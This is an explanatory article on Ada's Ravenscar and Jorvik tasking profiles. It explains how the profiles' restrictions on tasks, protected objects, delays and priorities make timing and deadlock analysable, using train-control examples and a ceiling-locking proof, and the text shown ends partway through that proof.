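# The Ravenscar and Jorvik profiles: restricting Ada tasking so that timing and deadlock can be analysed

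## Ada tasks, deadlines and the trouble with unrestricted tasking

The Ravenscar profile is a subset of the concurrency features of Ada, the programming language that the US Department of Defense made the common language for its mission-critical software in the 1980s. Engineers still use Ada in commercial aircraft, regional airspace control and railways, according to the annual report of the ISO working group that maintains the language (Rogers, 2025, *Convenor's Report, 2024-2025*). A profile is a named set of restrictions, which a programmer switches on with one line, `pragma Profile (Ravenscar);`. The compiler then rejects code that breaks the restrictions. Some violations appear only while the program runs, and the run-time system, the library code that creates and schedules the program's concurrent activities, handles those. Ravenscar fixes the set of concurrent activities and the ways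 they may wait for one another, so that engineers can calculate before the program runs whether every activity will finish on time. Jorvik is a less restrictive version of Ravenscar.

### Deadlines, tasks and priorities

A train's cab may have a device that checks whether the driver is awake. The driver has to send a signal at least every thirty seconds, or the program stops the train. If the railway requires the brake command to go out within half a second of a missed signal, that half second is a deadline. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* (2025) defines a deadline as the maximum time a task has to produce a response after something invokes it. This deadline is hard, meaning that missing it can cause an unacceptable failure of the whole system. Even a correct brake command is useless if it arrives five seconds late. The document also describes less strict tasks.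 A firm task may occasionally miss its deadline, though its late result is worthless, while a soft task's late result still has some value. Background work such as logging has no strict deadline.

The cab computer does other work as well. It might read the wheel speed every ten milliseconds, redraw the driver's display and respond to a door alarm. In Ada, each of these activities is a task, a sequence of statements that runs alongside others. A task that repeats at a fixed interval, like the speed reading, is periodic. A task that an event releases, like the response to the door alarm, is sporadic, provided the engineers can state a minimum gap between events. If alarms could arrive arbitrarily close together, the work they bring in any one second would have no limit, and the engineers could guarantee nothing about the timing of the other tasks. The engineers also need a worst-case execution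 time for every task, which is an upper bound on the processor time that one activation takes.

A single processor runs only one task at a time, so a scheduler has to choose which. Ravenscar uses priority-based preemption, in which every task has a priority and the scheduler always runs the highest-priority task that is ready. If the thirty seconds expire while the computer is halfway through redrawing the display, the scheduler interrupts the drawing, runs the brake task, and then returns to the display. The system can therefore react quickly, but a task can be interrupted almost anywhere in its code, so tasks that share data need protection from one another.

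### The cyclic executive

Designers of hard real-time systems long avoided that problem by not using separate tasks. They used a cyclic executive, a control program that repeatedly calls ordinary procedures in a fixed order. In *The Cyclic Executive Model and Ada*, Baker and Shaw (1988) gave what they believed was the first complete account of the method, and their small example shows most of its strengths and weaknesses.

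The example has four periodic processes. A needs 1 unit of time in every 10, B needs 3 in every 10, C needs 2 in every 20, and D needs 8 in every 20. The schedule repeats every 20 units, the lowest common multiple of the periods. This interval is called the major cycle, and a timer divides it into two frames of 10 units each. D is too long to fit into either frame beside the others, so the programmer cuts it into pieces of 2 units (D1) and 6 units (D2).

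| Frame | Calls, in order (time units) | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | A (1), B (3), C (2), D1 (2) | 2 |
| 10 to 20 | A (1), B (3), D2 (6) | 0 |

To analyse this schedule, the designer adds up the execution times in each frame. If those times are true upper bounds and no frame's total exceeds 10, every deadline will always be met. Sharing data cannot cause deadlock, a state in which tasks wait for one another and none can ever continue, because the designer can schedule each piece of work on shared data to finish before another begins.

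If B grows from 3 units to 4, the second frame takes 11 units and overruns, although the processor still has just enough time for everything. The only fix that keeps the frames is to cut D in a different place, into 3 and 5 units. The programmer has to rewrite D because B changed, even though the two may be unrelated. *Ada and Cyclic Runtime Scheduling*, Hood's paper from the software company SofTech, describes how programmers move functions between routines according to where there is time, how minor changes can require retuning the complete system, and how understanding any one component eventually requires knowledge of all of them.

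Awkward periods make it worse. Baker and Shaw require a frame to be at least as long as the longest uncut piece of work and to divide the major cycle evenly. A complete frame must also fit between each release of a process and its deadline. For a frame of length *m* and a process with period *p* and deadline *d*, this last condition is

2*m* − gcd(*m*, *p*) ≤ *d*,

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For three processes with periods of 14, 20 and 22 units, they found that only frames of 4, 5 or 7 units qualify. The major cycle is then 1,540 units, so even with the longest frames someone has to fill in a schedule of 220 of them, for three processes that together use less than a third of the processor.

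Sporadic events also fit badly. One standard method is to check for the event at regular intervals. If the response takes *c* units and has a deadline of *d*, and events come at least *g* units apart, the schedule must check every min(*d* − *c* + 1, *g*) units and reserve time for the full response at each check. For example, suppose an event happens at most once every 100 units and needs a 2-unit response within 10 units. The schedule has to check every 9 units, which reserves 22% of the processor for work that needs at most 2%. Baker and Shaw mention an alternative that reserves less processor time by leaving a little slack in every frame and treating a burst of events as an overrun, but this gives up the guarantee during bursts.

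### What Ada offers instead

Ada lets the programmer write each activity as a task and leaves the interleaving to the run-time system. Baker and Shaw were wary of this because hard real-time designers wanted determinism, and if Ada conflicted with that, they wrote, "Ada may lose". Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega (2017) recall in *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* that, for some years, the subsets of the 1983 language for high-integrity software left tasking out altogether.

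The original means of communication between tasks is the rendezvous. A task declares an entry, another task calls it, and the first task accepts the call. Whichever of them gets there first waits for the other, and the caller goes on waiting while the accepting task carries out any statements attached to the `accept`. The cab device makes a compact example, built here around a fragment in the standard's own chapter *9.7. Select Statements*:

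```ada
task Vigilance is
   entry Driver_Awake_Signal;
end Vigilance;

task body Vigilance is
begin
   loop
      select
         accept Driver_Awake_Signal;
      or
         delay 30.0;
         Stop_The_Train;
      end select;
   end loop;
end Vigilance;
```

The `select` statement here waits for the driver's signal or for thirty seconds, whichever comes first. Other forms let a caller cancel an entry call after a set time, or immediately if no task is ready to accept it. The most drastic form starts a computation and abandons it partway if a delay expires or another task answers a call.

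Two tasks can easily deadlock by rendezvous. If each calls an entry of the other before reaching its own `accept`, both wait forever, though the code of each task looks sensible when read alone.

A task can also stop another with `abort`, but the target may not stop at once. The Ada Reference Manual's *9.8 Abort of a Task* requires the target to complete certain operations first, such as one on shared data. The section also allows a task in the middle of a long calculation to keep running until it reaches one of a listed set of points, such as its next delay or entry call. How long the target takes to stop depends on where it was in its code when it was aborted.

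For shared data Ada has protected objects: data together with the operations on it, with the rule that one task at a time may change the data. A protected object can have entries too, and each of these carries a barrier, a condition that must be true before a caller goes ahead. The Ada Reference Manual's *9.4 Protected Units and Protected Objects* has an example of a resource that one task can hold at a time, slightly adapted here:

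```ada
protected type Resource is
   entry Seize;
   procedure Release;
private
   Free : Boolean := True;
end Resource;

protected body Resource is
   entry Seize when Free is
   begin
      Free := False;
   end Seize;

   procedure Release is
   begin
      Free := True;
   end Release;
end Resource;
```

A task that calls `Seize` while `Free` is false joins a queue. When the holder calls `Release`, the barrier becomes true and the run-time system lets the next caller through.

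The simplest tool is the suspension object, a true/false flag that a task can wait on. The waiting task calls `Suspend_Until_True (Go)`, and another task wakes it with `Set_True (Go)`. The flag carries no data and has no queue; the Ada Reference Manual's *D.10 Synchronous Task Control* makes it an error for a second task to wait on the same object.

### A wait without a bound

Each of these features is reasonable by itself, but when a program combines them freely, it is hard to work out how long a task might wait. In the following program, a train has one radio. The program creates a new task to report each routine event, and a separate task sends the emergency alarm. The procedures that wait for events and send messages are defined elsewhere.

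```ada
procedure Train is
   Radio : Resource;              --  the protected type above

   task type Reporter;
   type Reporter_Ref is access Reporter;
   task body Reporter is
   begin
      Radio.Seize;
      Send_Report;
      Radio.Release;
   end Reporter;

   task Emergency;
   task body Emergency is
   begin
      Wait_For_Alarm;
      Radio.Seize;                --  how long does this take?
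      Send_Alarm;
      Radio.Release;
   end Emergency;

   R : Reporter_Ref;
begin
   loop
      Wait_For_Event;
      R := new Reporter;          --  a new task, which starts at once
   end loop;
end Train;
```

By default, an entry queue is served in order of arrival (Ada Reference Manual, *9.5.3 Entry Calls*), so when the alarm comes, `Emergency` joins the queue behind every `Reporter` already there. If a report takes 0.2 seconds to send and *n* reporters have yet to finish, including the one holding the radio, `Emergency` waits up to 0.2*n* seconds even if nothing else competes for the processor. Three reporters can therefore make it miss a half-second deadline. Bounding the wait requires a maximum for *n*, but the program sets none, and a long enough burst of events will exceed any figure an engineer proposes. Memory use is also unbounded, since every new task needs its own stack.

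Full Ada offers partial remedies. The programmer can choose priority-ordered queues, one of the options in the Ada Reference Manual's *D.4 Entry Queuing Policies*, so that the alarm goes to the front. The alarm must still wait for the reporter that holds the radio, and higher-priority tasks can delay that reporter by using the processor. A timed entry call limits the wait for the radio, but if the time runs out, the alarm is not sent. The engineer may also know that events come at least a second apart, in which case reports of 0.2 seconds should never pile up on an otherwise idle processor. This is a good argument, but the code neither records nor enforces the gap, and a colleague could later add `new Reporter` elsewhere in the program.

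Real programs are harder to analyse than this one because they combine such queues with `select` statements and aborts. The language only partly specifies which of several waiting callers a `select` statement chooses, and an abort takes effect at some later point. Burns and colleagues wrote in 2017 that analysing an Ada application with unrestricted use of these features "is not currently feasible", and ISO/IEC kept the sentence in 2025. They therefore require the set of tasks to be static, each task to have a single kind of event that releases it, and all dependencies between tasks to run through protected objects.

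### History and standards

By the mid-1990s theorists could check hard deadlines for preemptive tasks, given suitable limits on how the tasks interact, and Ada had gained matching real-time features, but there was still no agreement on which limits to impose. In April 1997 the 8th International Real-Time Ada Workshop met in Ravenscar, a village on the Yorkshire coast. Two position papers led to a long discussion of tasking subsets, and by the end of the meeting the participants had defined the profile in nearly its present form. The next workshop, in March 1999, added suspension objects. *The Ravenscar Profile* (Burns, 1999), a short summary from that December, served as the working definition until the language standard had one.

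Sources differ on when the profile became part of the Ada standard. Burns and colleagues write that it has been a formal part of Ada since 2002, but that is when the workshop agreed the formal wording. The Annotated Ada Reference Manual's *D.13.1 The Ravenscar Profile*, which belongs to the Ada 2005 edition, lists the profile as new since Ada 95, and the Ada Resource Association dates the ISO amendment behind that edition to 2007. For the standard itself, 2007 is the safer date. ISO/IEC's *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* (2005) came out before the amendment and is dated 15 February 2005.

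Jorvik began as a product of the Ada compiler company AdaCore, which built it in 2016 as a relaxed version of Ravenscar and presented it at a conference the following year, according to the company's *An Introduction to Jorvik, the New Tasking Profile in Ada 2022* (2021). Jorvik is the Viking name for York, the city nearest to where Ravenscar's designers had met. Ada 2022 (ISO/IEC 8652:2023) adopted the profile, and the Ada Reference Manual now defines both profiles in *D.13 The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles*. Any unit that meets Ravenscar's requirements also meets Jorvik's.

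In January 2025 ISO replaced the 2005 guide with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 24718:2025, which it offers free of charge. Burns and Vardanega are its project editors, and much of the text closely follows their 2017 guide. The main substantive change is support for multicore processors, provided that tasks are assigned to cores statically. The specification is still guidance, and compiler writers are bound by the definition in the language standard. Rogers gives August 2028 as the target for the next edition of that standard.

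## What Ravenscar forbids and why

The official definition of Ravenscar is a list of prohibitions, but the features that survive are few enough to describe first.

### What remains

A Ravenscar program declares all its tasks at library level, directly in a package and not inside a procedure or another task. The tasks exist for as long as the program runs. Each is normally an endless loop that waits for one kind of event, does its work and waits again. A periodic task uses the statement `delay until` to wait for a point in time. An event-triggered task waits on a suspension object or on the entry of a protected object.

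Protected objects hold the data that tasks share. They too must be declared at library level, and each may have at most one entry, with at most one caller waiting on it. Programmers may also mark individual variables as atomic, which makes each read or write indivisible. ISO/IEC prefer protected objects because they are safe without extra rules about which task reads or writes when.

This complete periodic task reads the train's wheel speed. It follows the template in the guide by Burns and colleagues and adds a protected object for the result.

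```ada
package Wheel is
   protected Speed with Priority => 20 is
      procedure Put (S : Float);
      function Get return Float;
   private
      Latest : Float := 0.0;
   end Speed;

   task Reader with Priority => 20;
end Wheel;

with Ada.Real_Time;  use Ada.Real_Time;
with Sensor;                      --  supplies Read, defined elsewhere

package body Wheel is
   protected body Speed is
      procedure Put (S : Float) is
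      begin
         Latest := S;
      end Put;

      function Get return Float is
      begin
         return Latest;
      end Get;
   end Speed;

   task body Reader is
      Period : constant Time_Span := Milliseconds (10);
      Next   : Time := Clock + Period;
   begin
      loop
         delay until Next;
         Speed.Put (Sensor.Read);
         Next := Next + Period;
      end loop;
   end Reader;
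end Wheel;
```

`Next` holds an absolute time. Each pass adds 10 milliseconds to the previous release time, so a late finish does not shift later cycles. The display task gets the speed by calling `Speed.Get`. The priority of `Speed` is its ceiling priority, which must be at least as high as that of every task that uses it. An engineer can now describe `Reader` by its period of 10 ms, its priority of 20 and the worst-case execution time of its loop body.

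The door alarm needs an interrupt handler and a task that responds:

```ada
protected Door
   with Interrupt_Priority => System.Interrupt_Priority'Last
is
   entry Wait;
   procedure Alarm with Attach_Handler => Door_Interrupt;
private
   Signalled : Boolean := False;
end Door;

protected body Door is
   entry Wait when Signalled is
   begin
      Signalled := False;
   end Wait;

   procedure Alarm is
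   begin
      Signalled := True;
   end Alarm;
end Door;

task body Door_Response is
begin
   loop
      Door.Wait;
      Handle_Door;
   end loop;
end Door_Response;
```

When the hardware raises the interrupt, `Alarm` sets a flag and finishes. `Door_Response` does the longer work at an ordinary priority, with interrupts enabled. Because the flag is only true or false, two alarms that arrive before the task returns to `Door.Wait` count as one.

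A sporadic task also needs a minimum gap between releases. The programmer can enforce one by computing `Next := Clock + Minimum_Gap` straight after `Door.Wait` and ending the loop with `delay until Next`. The task then has two places to wait, which would usually complicate the analysis, but here the two waits always alternate and the delay only spaces out the releases.

### The full list

The Ada Reference Manual's *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles* defines Ravenscar as three policy settings and 26 restrictions. Under `FIFO_Within_Priorities`, higher-priority tasks preempt lower-priority ones, and tasks of equal priority run in order of arrival. `Ceiling_Locking` governs access to protected objects. `Detect_Blocking` makes it an error for a task to try to wait while inside a protected operation.

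The table below groups the restrictions by purpose, largely as Burns and colleagues do. If the table lists a package, the program may not use that package.

| Purpose | Restriction | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks and handlers | `No_Task_Allocators` | Creating tasks with `new` |
| | `No_Task_Hierarchy` | Tasks inside procedures or other tasks |
| | `No_Task_Termination` | Tasks that end |
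| | `No_Specific_Termination_Handlers` | A handler for the end of one particular task |
| | `No_Abort_Statements` | Aborting a task |
| | `No_Dynamic_Priorities` | Changing priorities while the program runs |
| | `No_Dynamic_Attachment` | Changing interrupt handlers while the program runs |
| | `No_Local_Timing_Events` | Timing events (procedures that run at a set time) inside procedures or tasks |
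| Fixed communication | `Max_Task_Entries => 0` | Entries on tasks, and so the rendezvous |
| | `No_Select_Statements` | Every form of `select` |
| | `No_Local_Protected_Objects` | Protected objects inside procedures or tasks |
| | `No_Protected_Type_Allocators` | Creating protected objects with `new` |
| Bounded memory | `No_Implicit_Heap_Allocations` | Heap use that the source code does not request |
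| | `Ada.Task_Attributes` | Attaching extra data to tasks at run time |
| Deterministic execution | `Max_Protected_Entries => 1` | A second entry on a protected object |
| | `Max_Entry_Queue_Length => 1` | A second waiting caller on an entry |
| | `Simple_Barriers` | Barriers that need computation |
| | `No_Requeue_Statements` | Moving a waiting caller to another queue |
| | `No_Relative_Delay` | Waiting for a length of time |
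| | `Ada.Calendar` | Timing by the calendar clock |
| | `Ada.Asynchronous_Task_Control` | Pausing another task |
| | `Ada.Synchronous_Barriers` | Releasing a group of tasks together |
| Simple run-time system | `Ada.Execution_Time.Timers` | A handler that runs when a task has used a set amount of processor time |
| | `Ada.Execution_Time.Group_Budgets` | A processor-time budget that several tasks share |
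| Fixed processors | `No_Dynamic_CPU_Assignment` | Choosing a task's processor at run time |
| | `System.Multiprocessors.Dispatching_Domains` | Groups of processors that share tasks |

### A fixed set of tasks

The program `Train` in the previous section created a new `Reporter` for every event, so nobody could say how many reporters would be ahead of the emergency alarm. `No_Task_Allocators` forbids the line `R := new Reporter`. After start-up, the set of tasks can no longer grow, so an engineer can list every task and add up their demands for processor time and stack memory. An early summary of the profile by Burns also included the restriction `Max_Tasks => N`, with `N` set by each application, but the current list omits it.

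`No_Task_Hierarchy` also rejects `Emergency`, because that task is declared inside `Train`. In Ada, a procedure cannot return until the tasks declared in it have ended. If procedures could contain tasks, the time a procedure takes would depend on when those tasks get the processor and what they wait for, so an engineer could not bound it from the procedure's own code. According to the Annotated Ada Reference Manual's *Tasking Restrictions*, the rule excludes even a function that returns an object containing a task, because the task would briefly depend on the return statement.

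Ravenscar bans termination for a different reason: a task's job could stop without anyone noticing, and it would stop for good because the program cannot create a replacement. Termination cannot overload the other tasks, since it frees processor time for them. But if the task that checks the driver's signals ended after an unexpected error, the display would still work and the train would keep running without the check. The restriction makes the end of any task a fault, though it cannot by itself prevent the error that causes it. Compiler vendors have to document how their run-time system responds. It may let the task end silently, hold it in a suspended state or call a handler. `No_Specific_Termination_Handlers` allows only one such handler for the whole program.

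Ravenscar forbids `abort`. If a program used it, an engineer would have to consider every point at which a task might stop and the state of the program's data at each, and would also have to bound the time until the task actually stopped. Burns and colleagues justify the ban on the grounds that abort makes execution less predictable, and that removing it, along with the form of `select` that abandons a computation, makes the run-time system much smaller and simpler. An earlier wording banned calls to the library procedure `Abort_Task`, but a programmer could still reach the procedure by giving it another name. The current wording forbids any reference to the procedure.

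Fixed priorities let an engineer determine which tasks can interrupt a given task. If the display task, normally at priority 5, could raise itself to 25, it could hold up `Reader`, at priority 20, while it redrew the screen. The engineer would then have to work out every moment when this might happen. `No_Dynamic_Priorities` prevents this. A task's priority can still rise temporarily while it is inside a protected object, but only to the object's fixed ceiling.

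Interrupt handlers take processor time from tasks just as higher-priority tasks do, so they must be fixed too. In `Door`, the source code links `Alarm` to `Door_Interrupt`, so the engineer knows which procedure will run and can bound the time it takes. Timing events must be declared at library level for the same reason.

### Fixed means of communication

The cab device from the previous section, `Vigilance`, would not compile under Ravenscar. It has a task entry, and its `select` statement combines an `accept` with a relative delay.

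A caller's wait in a rendezvous depends on everything the called task does before it reaches its `accept`. If the called task is waiting for a third task, the caller waits for that one too. To bound the wait for a single call, an engineer might have to trace the control flow of much of the program. `Max_Task_Entries => 0` and `No_Select_Statements` remove the rendezvous, along with entry calls that the caller can cancel. Tasks can then wait for one another only at protected entries and suspension objects.

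Banning `select` also makes it easier to state how often a task runs. A task that accepts either a door alarm or a driver's signal has no single release pattern, and the minimum gap between its releases depends on the relative timing of the two kinds of event. If each task handles only one kind of event, the schedulability analysis can use a single minimum gap for each sporadic task.

Protected objects have to be static as well. A task's blocking time, the longest a lower-priority task can hold it up, depends on which tasks use each object and how long each operation takes. If a program could create protected objects as it ran, this information would not be available for analysis beforehand. Local protected objects would be of little use anyway, since data that only one task can reach does not need protection from other tasks.

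### Bounded memory

Because the set of tasks is fixed, the linker or start-up code can set aside memory for every stack. Memory use can still grow if the run-time system or compiler-generated code takes space from the heap, the pool for storage allocated while a program runs. `No_Implicit_Heap_Allocations` forbids this, though the language lets each vendor decide which operations are affected. Ravenscar also bans `Ada.Task_Attributes`, because attaching data to a task may require new memory.

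These rules limit only the memory that the implementation allocates implicitly. The programmer may still use `new` to create an ordinary record or array, and a loop that does so can exhaust the heap.

The memory rules have less to do with deadlines than Ravenscar's other restrictions. *Predefined Profiles*, a chapter of AdaCore's compiler manual, describes the heap restriction as unrelated to tasking and says that dropping it need not affect timing analysis. Ravenscar includes it because the profile also serves programs that need formal certification or verification.

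### Bounded work inside a protected object

When a task finishes the body of a protected procedure, the run-time system tests the object's barriers again before the call ends. If a waiting caller may now go ahead, the system runs the entry for that caller. ISO/IEC call the code that does this the epilogue, and an engineer has to include its running time in the time the protected call takes.

In full Ada, the epilogue can be long. If a protected object has five entries and eight waiting callers, one procedure call could trigger eight entry bodies, with the barriers tested again after each. If several barriers open at once, the engineer also has to consider which caller goes first.

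Ravenscar allows each protected object one entry, with at most one caller waiting on it. After `Alarm` sets `Signalled`, the epilogue tests a Boolean and runs the body of `Wait` at most once. The total time is therefore that of the procedure, the test and one entry body, which an engineer can work out from a few lines of source code.

`Simple_Barriers` keeps the barrier test short by requiring each barrier to be a constant expression or the name of a Boolean stored in the protected object. If `Wait` could have a barrier such as `when Enough_Signals (Count)`, the engineer would need a worst-case time for the function, which might also change data or raise an exception inside the run-time system. AdaCore points out that the language does not specify how often the run-time system evaluates a barrier, so a barrier that incremented a counter could behave differently under another compiler. Since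 Ada 2022, the Boolean may be part of a record or array inside the object, and the test still needs no computation.

Suppose the radio program declares a fixed number of reporters and puts `Radio` at library level. If a reporter holds the radio and nobody else is waiting, `Emergency` can wait with only that reporter ahead of it. If a second reporter is already waiting, the queue limit of one makes the alarm's call fail with `Program_Error`, which may be as bad for an emergency alarm as a long wait. The engineer therefore has to show from the design that two tasks will never wait for the radio at once.

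Ravenscar forbids requeue because it would undermine these bounds. In full Ada, an entry body can move its caller to the queue of another entry, for example when a task asks for more memory blocks than are free. The caller then has to wait for that entry's barrier to open, and it may be requeued again after that. Without requeue, the engineer has only one barrier to analyse for each call.

Synchronous barriers, which hold tasks until a set number has arrived and then release them together, were legal under the profile in the published Ada 2012 standard. A later correction banned them because, according to a note in the Ada Reference Manual, "each waiting point can only block (and release) a single task". The profile also bans `Ada.Asynchronous_Task_Control` because it would add another source of delay by letting one task pause another at any point.

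### Why relative delays are unsafe for periodic tasks

The 1983 version of Ada had no `delay until`. A programmer who wanted a periodic task used a relative delay, computed from the clock. The language manual's own example, in *Delay Statements, Duration, and Time*, contained this line:

```ada
delay NEXT_TIME - CLOCK;
```

To execute the statement, the task subtracts the current time from its next release time and then suspends itself for the resulting duration. A higher-priority task can interrupt between these two steps.

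Suppose `Reader` uses this statement and should next run at 100 ms. It reaches the delay at 92 ms and reads the clock, but the brake task immediately preempts it for 4 ms.

| Time (ms) | With `delay Next - Clock` | With `delay until Next` |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | `Reader` computes a delay of 100 − 92 = 8 | `Reader` has the value 100 |
| 92 to 96 | The brake task runs | The brake task runs |
| 96 | `Reader` starts an 8 ms delay | `Reader` suspends until 100 |
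| 100 | `Reader` is still suspended | `Reader` becomes ready |
| 104 | `Reader` becomes ready, 4 ms late | |

If the brake task ran until 102 ms instead, the relative delay would end at 110 ms, a full period late. With `delay until 100`, `Reader` would be ready again at 102 ms without waiting, because 100 ms would already have passed.

The error does not build up, because the next release is still due at 110. The 1983 manual noted this and warned that the interval between two passes was only approximate. The irregularity still affects other tasks. With releases at 104 and 110, `Reader` runs twice within about 7 ms, but an analysis based on a 10 ms period would allow for only one run in that time. A lower-priority task could therefore miss a deadline it was calculated to meet. Testing may not reveal the problem, because the interruption has to fall within a few instructions.

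A simpler loop that ends with `delay 0.01` does worse. If the work takes 2 ms, each cycle lasts at least 12 ms, so the task runs at most about 83 times a second instead of 100.

Programmers knew of the problem long before Ravenscar. In the online discussion message *Re: On Priority Scheduling and Priority*, stt (1988) reported several complaints about interruption between reading the clock and starting the delay, and suggested a statement that would take a time instead of a duration. Ada 95 provided such a statement.

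`delay until` fixes when a task becomes ready. The task may still start later if higher-priority tasks are running, but schedulability analysis can calculate how much later.

`No_Relative_Delay` bans all relative delay statements, even where one would be correct. AdaCore's example is a relay that must not switch more than a certain number of times per second. A relative delay after each switch enforces that limit, and waking slightly late does no harm.

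The ban on `Ada.Calendar` also protects release times. Its clock has to cover about 200 years and is generally much coarser than the real-time clock. Ada also allows it to run backwards, so a task that relied on it could wake at the wrong time after someone corrected the date. The clock in `Ada.Real_Time` can only move forwards.

### What the profile leaves alone

Ravenscar restricts tasking but hardly limits the sequential code inside each task. A program can comply with the profile even if a task contains an unbounded loop or calls a recursive procedure. Either can make it impossible to find a worst-case execution time, and recursion can also overflow the stack.

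Ravenscar does not restrict exceptions either. If `Sensor.Read` raises one and nothing handles it, `Reader` stops reading the wheel speed. `Speed.Get` keeps returning the last value, so the display could show 80 km/h after the train has stopped. An unhandled exception can also silently end an interrupt handler partway through.

Ada has separate restrictions for such matters, and projects can add them to Ravenscar. For example, the Ada Reference Manual's *High Integrity Restrictions* include `No_Allocators`, which bans explicit `new`, and `No_Exceptions`, which removes exception handlers and the run-time checks the compiler would generate. Burns and colleagues warn that the hardware can still raise an exception under `No_Exceptions`. If a removed check would have failed, the program's behaviour becomes undefined, so they recommend the restriction only where engineers have shown by other means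 that no check can fail.

By default, a task may start running before the program has initialised all its packages, and could read data that has no value yet. The setting `Partition_Elaboration_Policy (Sequential)` delays the tasks until initialisation is complete, but it is not part of Ravenscar.

Code can follow the tasking rules and still be hard to analyse. A programmer could put three `delay until` statements in `Reader`, or make it wait on an entry halfway through its work. Burns and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who intends to do the timing calculations use a small number of task templates, like the periodic one above.

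### Tasks that run too long

All these calculations rely on correct worst-case execution times. In *Execution-Time Clocks and Ravenscar Kernels*, de la Puente and Zamorano explain that cache memories make execution times hard to predict. A very cautious estimate wastes processor time, while a tight one may be too low. A task that runs longer than its estimate (an overrun) can make other tasks miss their deadlines, even when they share no data with it.

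A cyclic executive can easily detect an overrun. If work is still running when the timer interrupt marks the end of its frame, something has overrun, and the executive can switch to an emergency schedule. Under preemptive scheduling, a task that is still running at a particular moment may not indicate an overrun, because it may have been interrupted earlier.

Full Ada has execution-time timers, which let a program run a handler as soon as a task has used a set amount of processor time (Ada Reference Manual, *Execution Time Timers*). Group budgets do the same for several tasks that share an allowance. Ravenscar excludes both to keep the run-time system simple, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this makes recovery from timing errors harder to program.

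The profile does keep the clock that measures how much processor time a task has used. `Reader` can check itself, using a method that de la Puente and Zamorano describe:

```ada
Start := Ada.Execution_Time.Clock;
Speed.Put (Sensor.Read);
if Ada.Execution_Time.Clock - Start > Budget then
   Report_Overrun;
end if;
```

The check comes after the work, so other tasks may already have missed their deadlines. If `Sensor.Read` never returns, the check never happens.

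De la Puente and Zamorano also proposed a faster method, in which a timer wakes a highest-priority supervisor task as soon as the budget runs out. Writing before Ravenscar entered the standard, they judged the timers then under discussion to be compatible with the profile, but the standard later excluded timers from it.

Earlier detection would have solved only part of the problem, because the known recovery methods stopped the faulty task or lowered its priority, and a Ravenscar program can do neither. De la Puente and Zamorano concluded that the run-time system would have to provide a way to stop a task, halt the whole system safely or reset it. The standard does not include the package they proposed for this.

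The profile still allows some protection. A periodic task with a higher priority than `Reader` can read `Reader`'s execution-time clock and detect that `Reader` is stuck. It could then apply the brakes itself, since it can interrupt `Reader`. However, it cannot stop `Reader`, so any lower-priority task on the same processor, such as the display, would remain frozen until something reset the computer.

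## How ceiling locking prevents deadlock over shared data

Ravenscar's `Ceiling_Locking` setting determines the priority at which a task runs while it is inside a protected object. It limits how long an urgent task can wait for shared data, and on a single processor it prevents deadlock over that data.

### Priority inversion

Suppose the train's computer keeps a journal of events in memory. The task `Logger`, at priority 2, occasionally tidies the journal, which takes 2 ms. `Brake`, at priority 25, writes to the journal before it acts. `Display`, at priority 5, takes 50 ms to redraw the screen and never touches the journal. For now, assume an ordinary lock protects the journal and does not change the tasks' priorities.

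`Logger` takes the lock. An instant later `Brake` becomes ready, interrupts `Logger`, requests the lock and has to wait. `Logger` resumes, but then `Display` becomes ready and interrupts it for 50 ms to redraw the screen. When `Display` is done, `Logger` finishes its 2 ms of work and releases the lock. `Brake` has waited 52 ms.

Priority inversion occurs when a lower-priority task holds up a higher-priority one. `Brake` cannot avoid the 2 ms wait, because the journal would be inconsistent if `Brake` interrupted the update halfway through. The other 50 ms serve no purpose, and the wait can be even longer because any other task of intermediate priority can add its own running time, as Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990) point out in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*.

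One remedy is to forbid all preemption while a task holds a lock. Sha and colleagues consider this suitable only for very short operations, because a long one would needlessly delay urgent tasks that do not use the shared data.

### The ceiling rule

Under `Ceiling_Locking`, a task runs at a protected object's ceiling priority while it is inside the object. The journal's ceiling is 25 because `Brake` uses it.

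| Time (ms) | Ordinary lock | Ceiling locking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `Logger` takes the lock and stays at priority 2 | `Logger` enters the journal and rises to priority 25 |
| Just after 0 | `Brake` asks for the lock and waits; `Display` interrupts `Logger` | `Brake` and `Display` become ready, but neither has a priority above 25 |
| 2 | `Display` is still running | `Logger` leaves and drops to priority 2; `Brake` runs |
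| 50 | `Display` finishes; `Logger` resumes | |
| 52 | `Logger` releases the lock; `Brake` runs | |

`Brake` now waits at most 2 ms, but `Display` may wait 2 ms for a journal it never uses. A task at priority 30 could still interrupt `Logger` at any moment, which a general ban on preemption would prevent.

According to the Ada Rapporteur Group's *D.3 Priority Ceiling Locking*, a protected object's ceiling must be at least as high as each caller's active priority, which is the priority at which the task is running when it makes the call. If a caller's active priority is higher than the ceiling, the run-time system raises `Program_Error`. If the programmer specifies no priority for a protected object without interrupt handlers, its ceiling is the highest priority below the interrupt levels.

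Objects with interrupt handlers have ceilings in the interrupt range. The `Door` object in the previous section has the highest ceiling, so while a task is inside it, the processor holds back every interrupt that it can block. This protects the flag in `Door` from the interrupt handler as well as from other tasks.

### Why no task finds an object occupied

On one processor, the rule ensures that no task ever calls a protected object while another task is inside it. The proof needs three premises besides the single processor:

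- **Correct ceilings.** No task calls an object from an active priority above the object's ceiling.
- **No suspension inside.** A task never waits for a time or an event during a protected operation. `Detect_Blocking` turns any attempt into a `Program_Error`.
- **First-in-first-out order within a priority.** Only a task of strictly higher priority can preempt the running task. The preempted task goes to the head of the queue for its active priority, while a task that has just finished waiting joins the tail of its queue. *D.2. Priority Scheduling* sets out these rules under `FIFO_Within_Priorities`.

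Now take any task *L* that is inside an object *P* with ceiling *c*.

1. *L*'s active priority is at least *c*. It rose to *c* when *L* entered *P*. If *L* has gone on from *P* into another object, that object's ceiling is at least *c* as well, or the call would have broken the premise of correct ceilings.
2. *L* has not suspended, so it is either running or preempted.
3. If *L* is running, no other task is running, so no other task can call *P*.
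4. If a task *H* has preempted *L*, *H*'s priority is strictly higher than *L*'s active priority, and therefore above *c*. *H* became ready after a wait, and tasks never wait inside protected objects, so this is *H*'s own priority and not one it has borrowed from a ceiling. Ravenscar forbids changes to it.
5. Until *L* resumes, only tasks like *H* can run. *L* is ready and at the head of its queue, so it goes before every task of equal or lower priority.
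6. Tasks like *H* cannot call *P*, because their priorities are above its ceiling. Therefore no task calls *P* before *L* has left.

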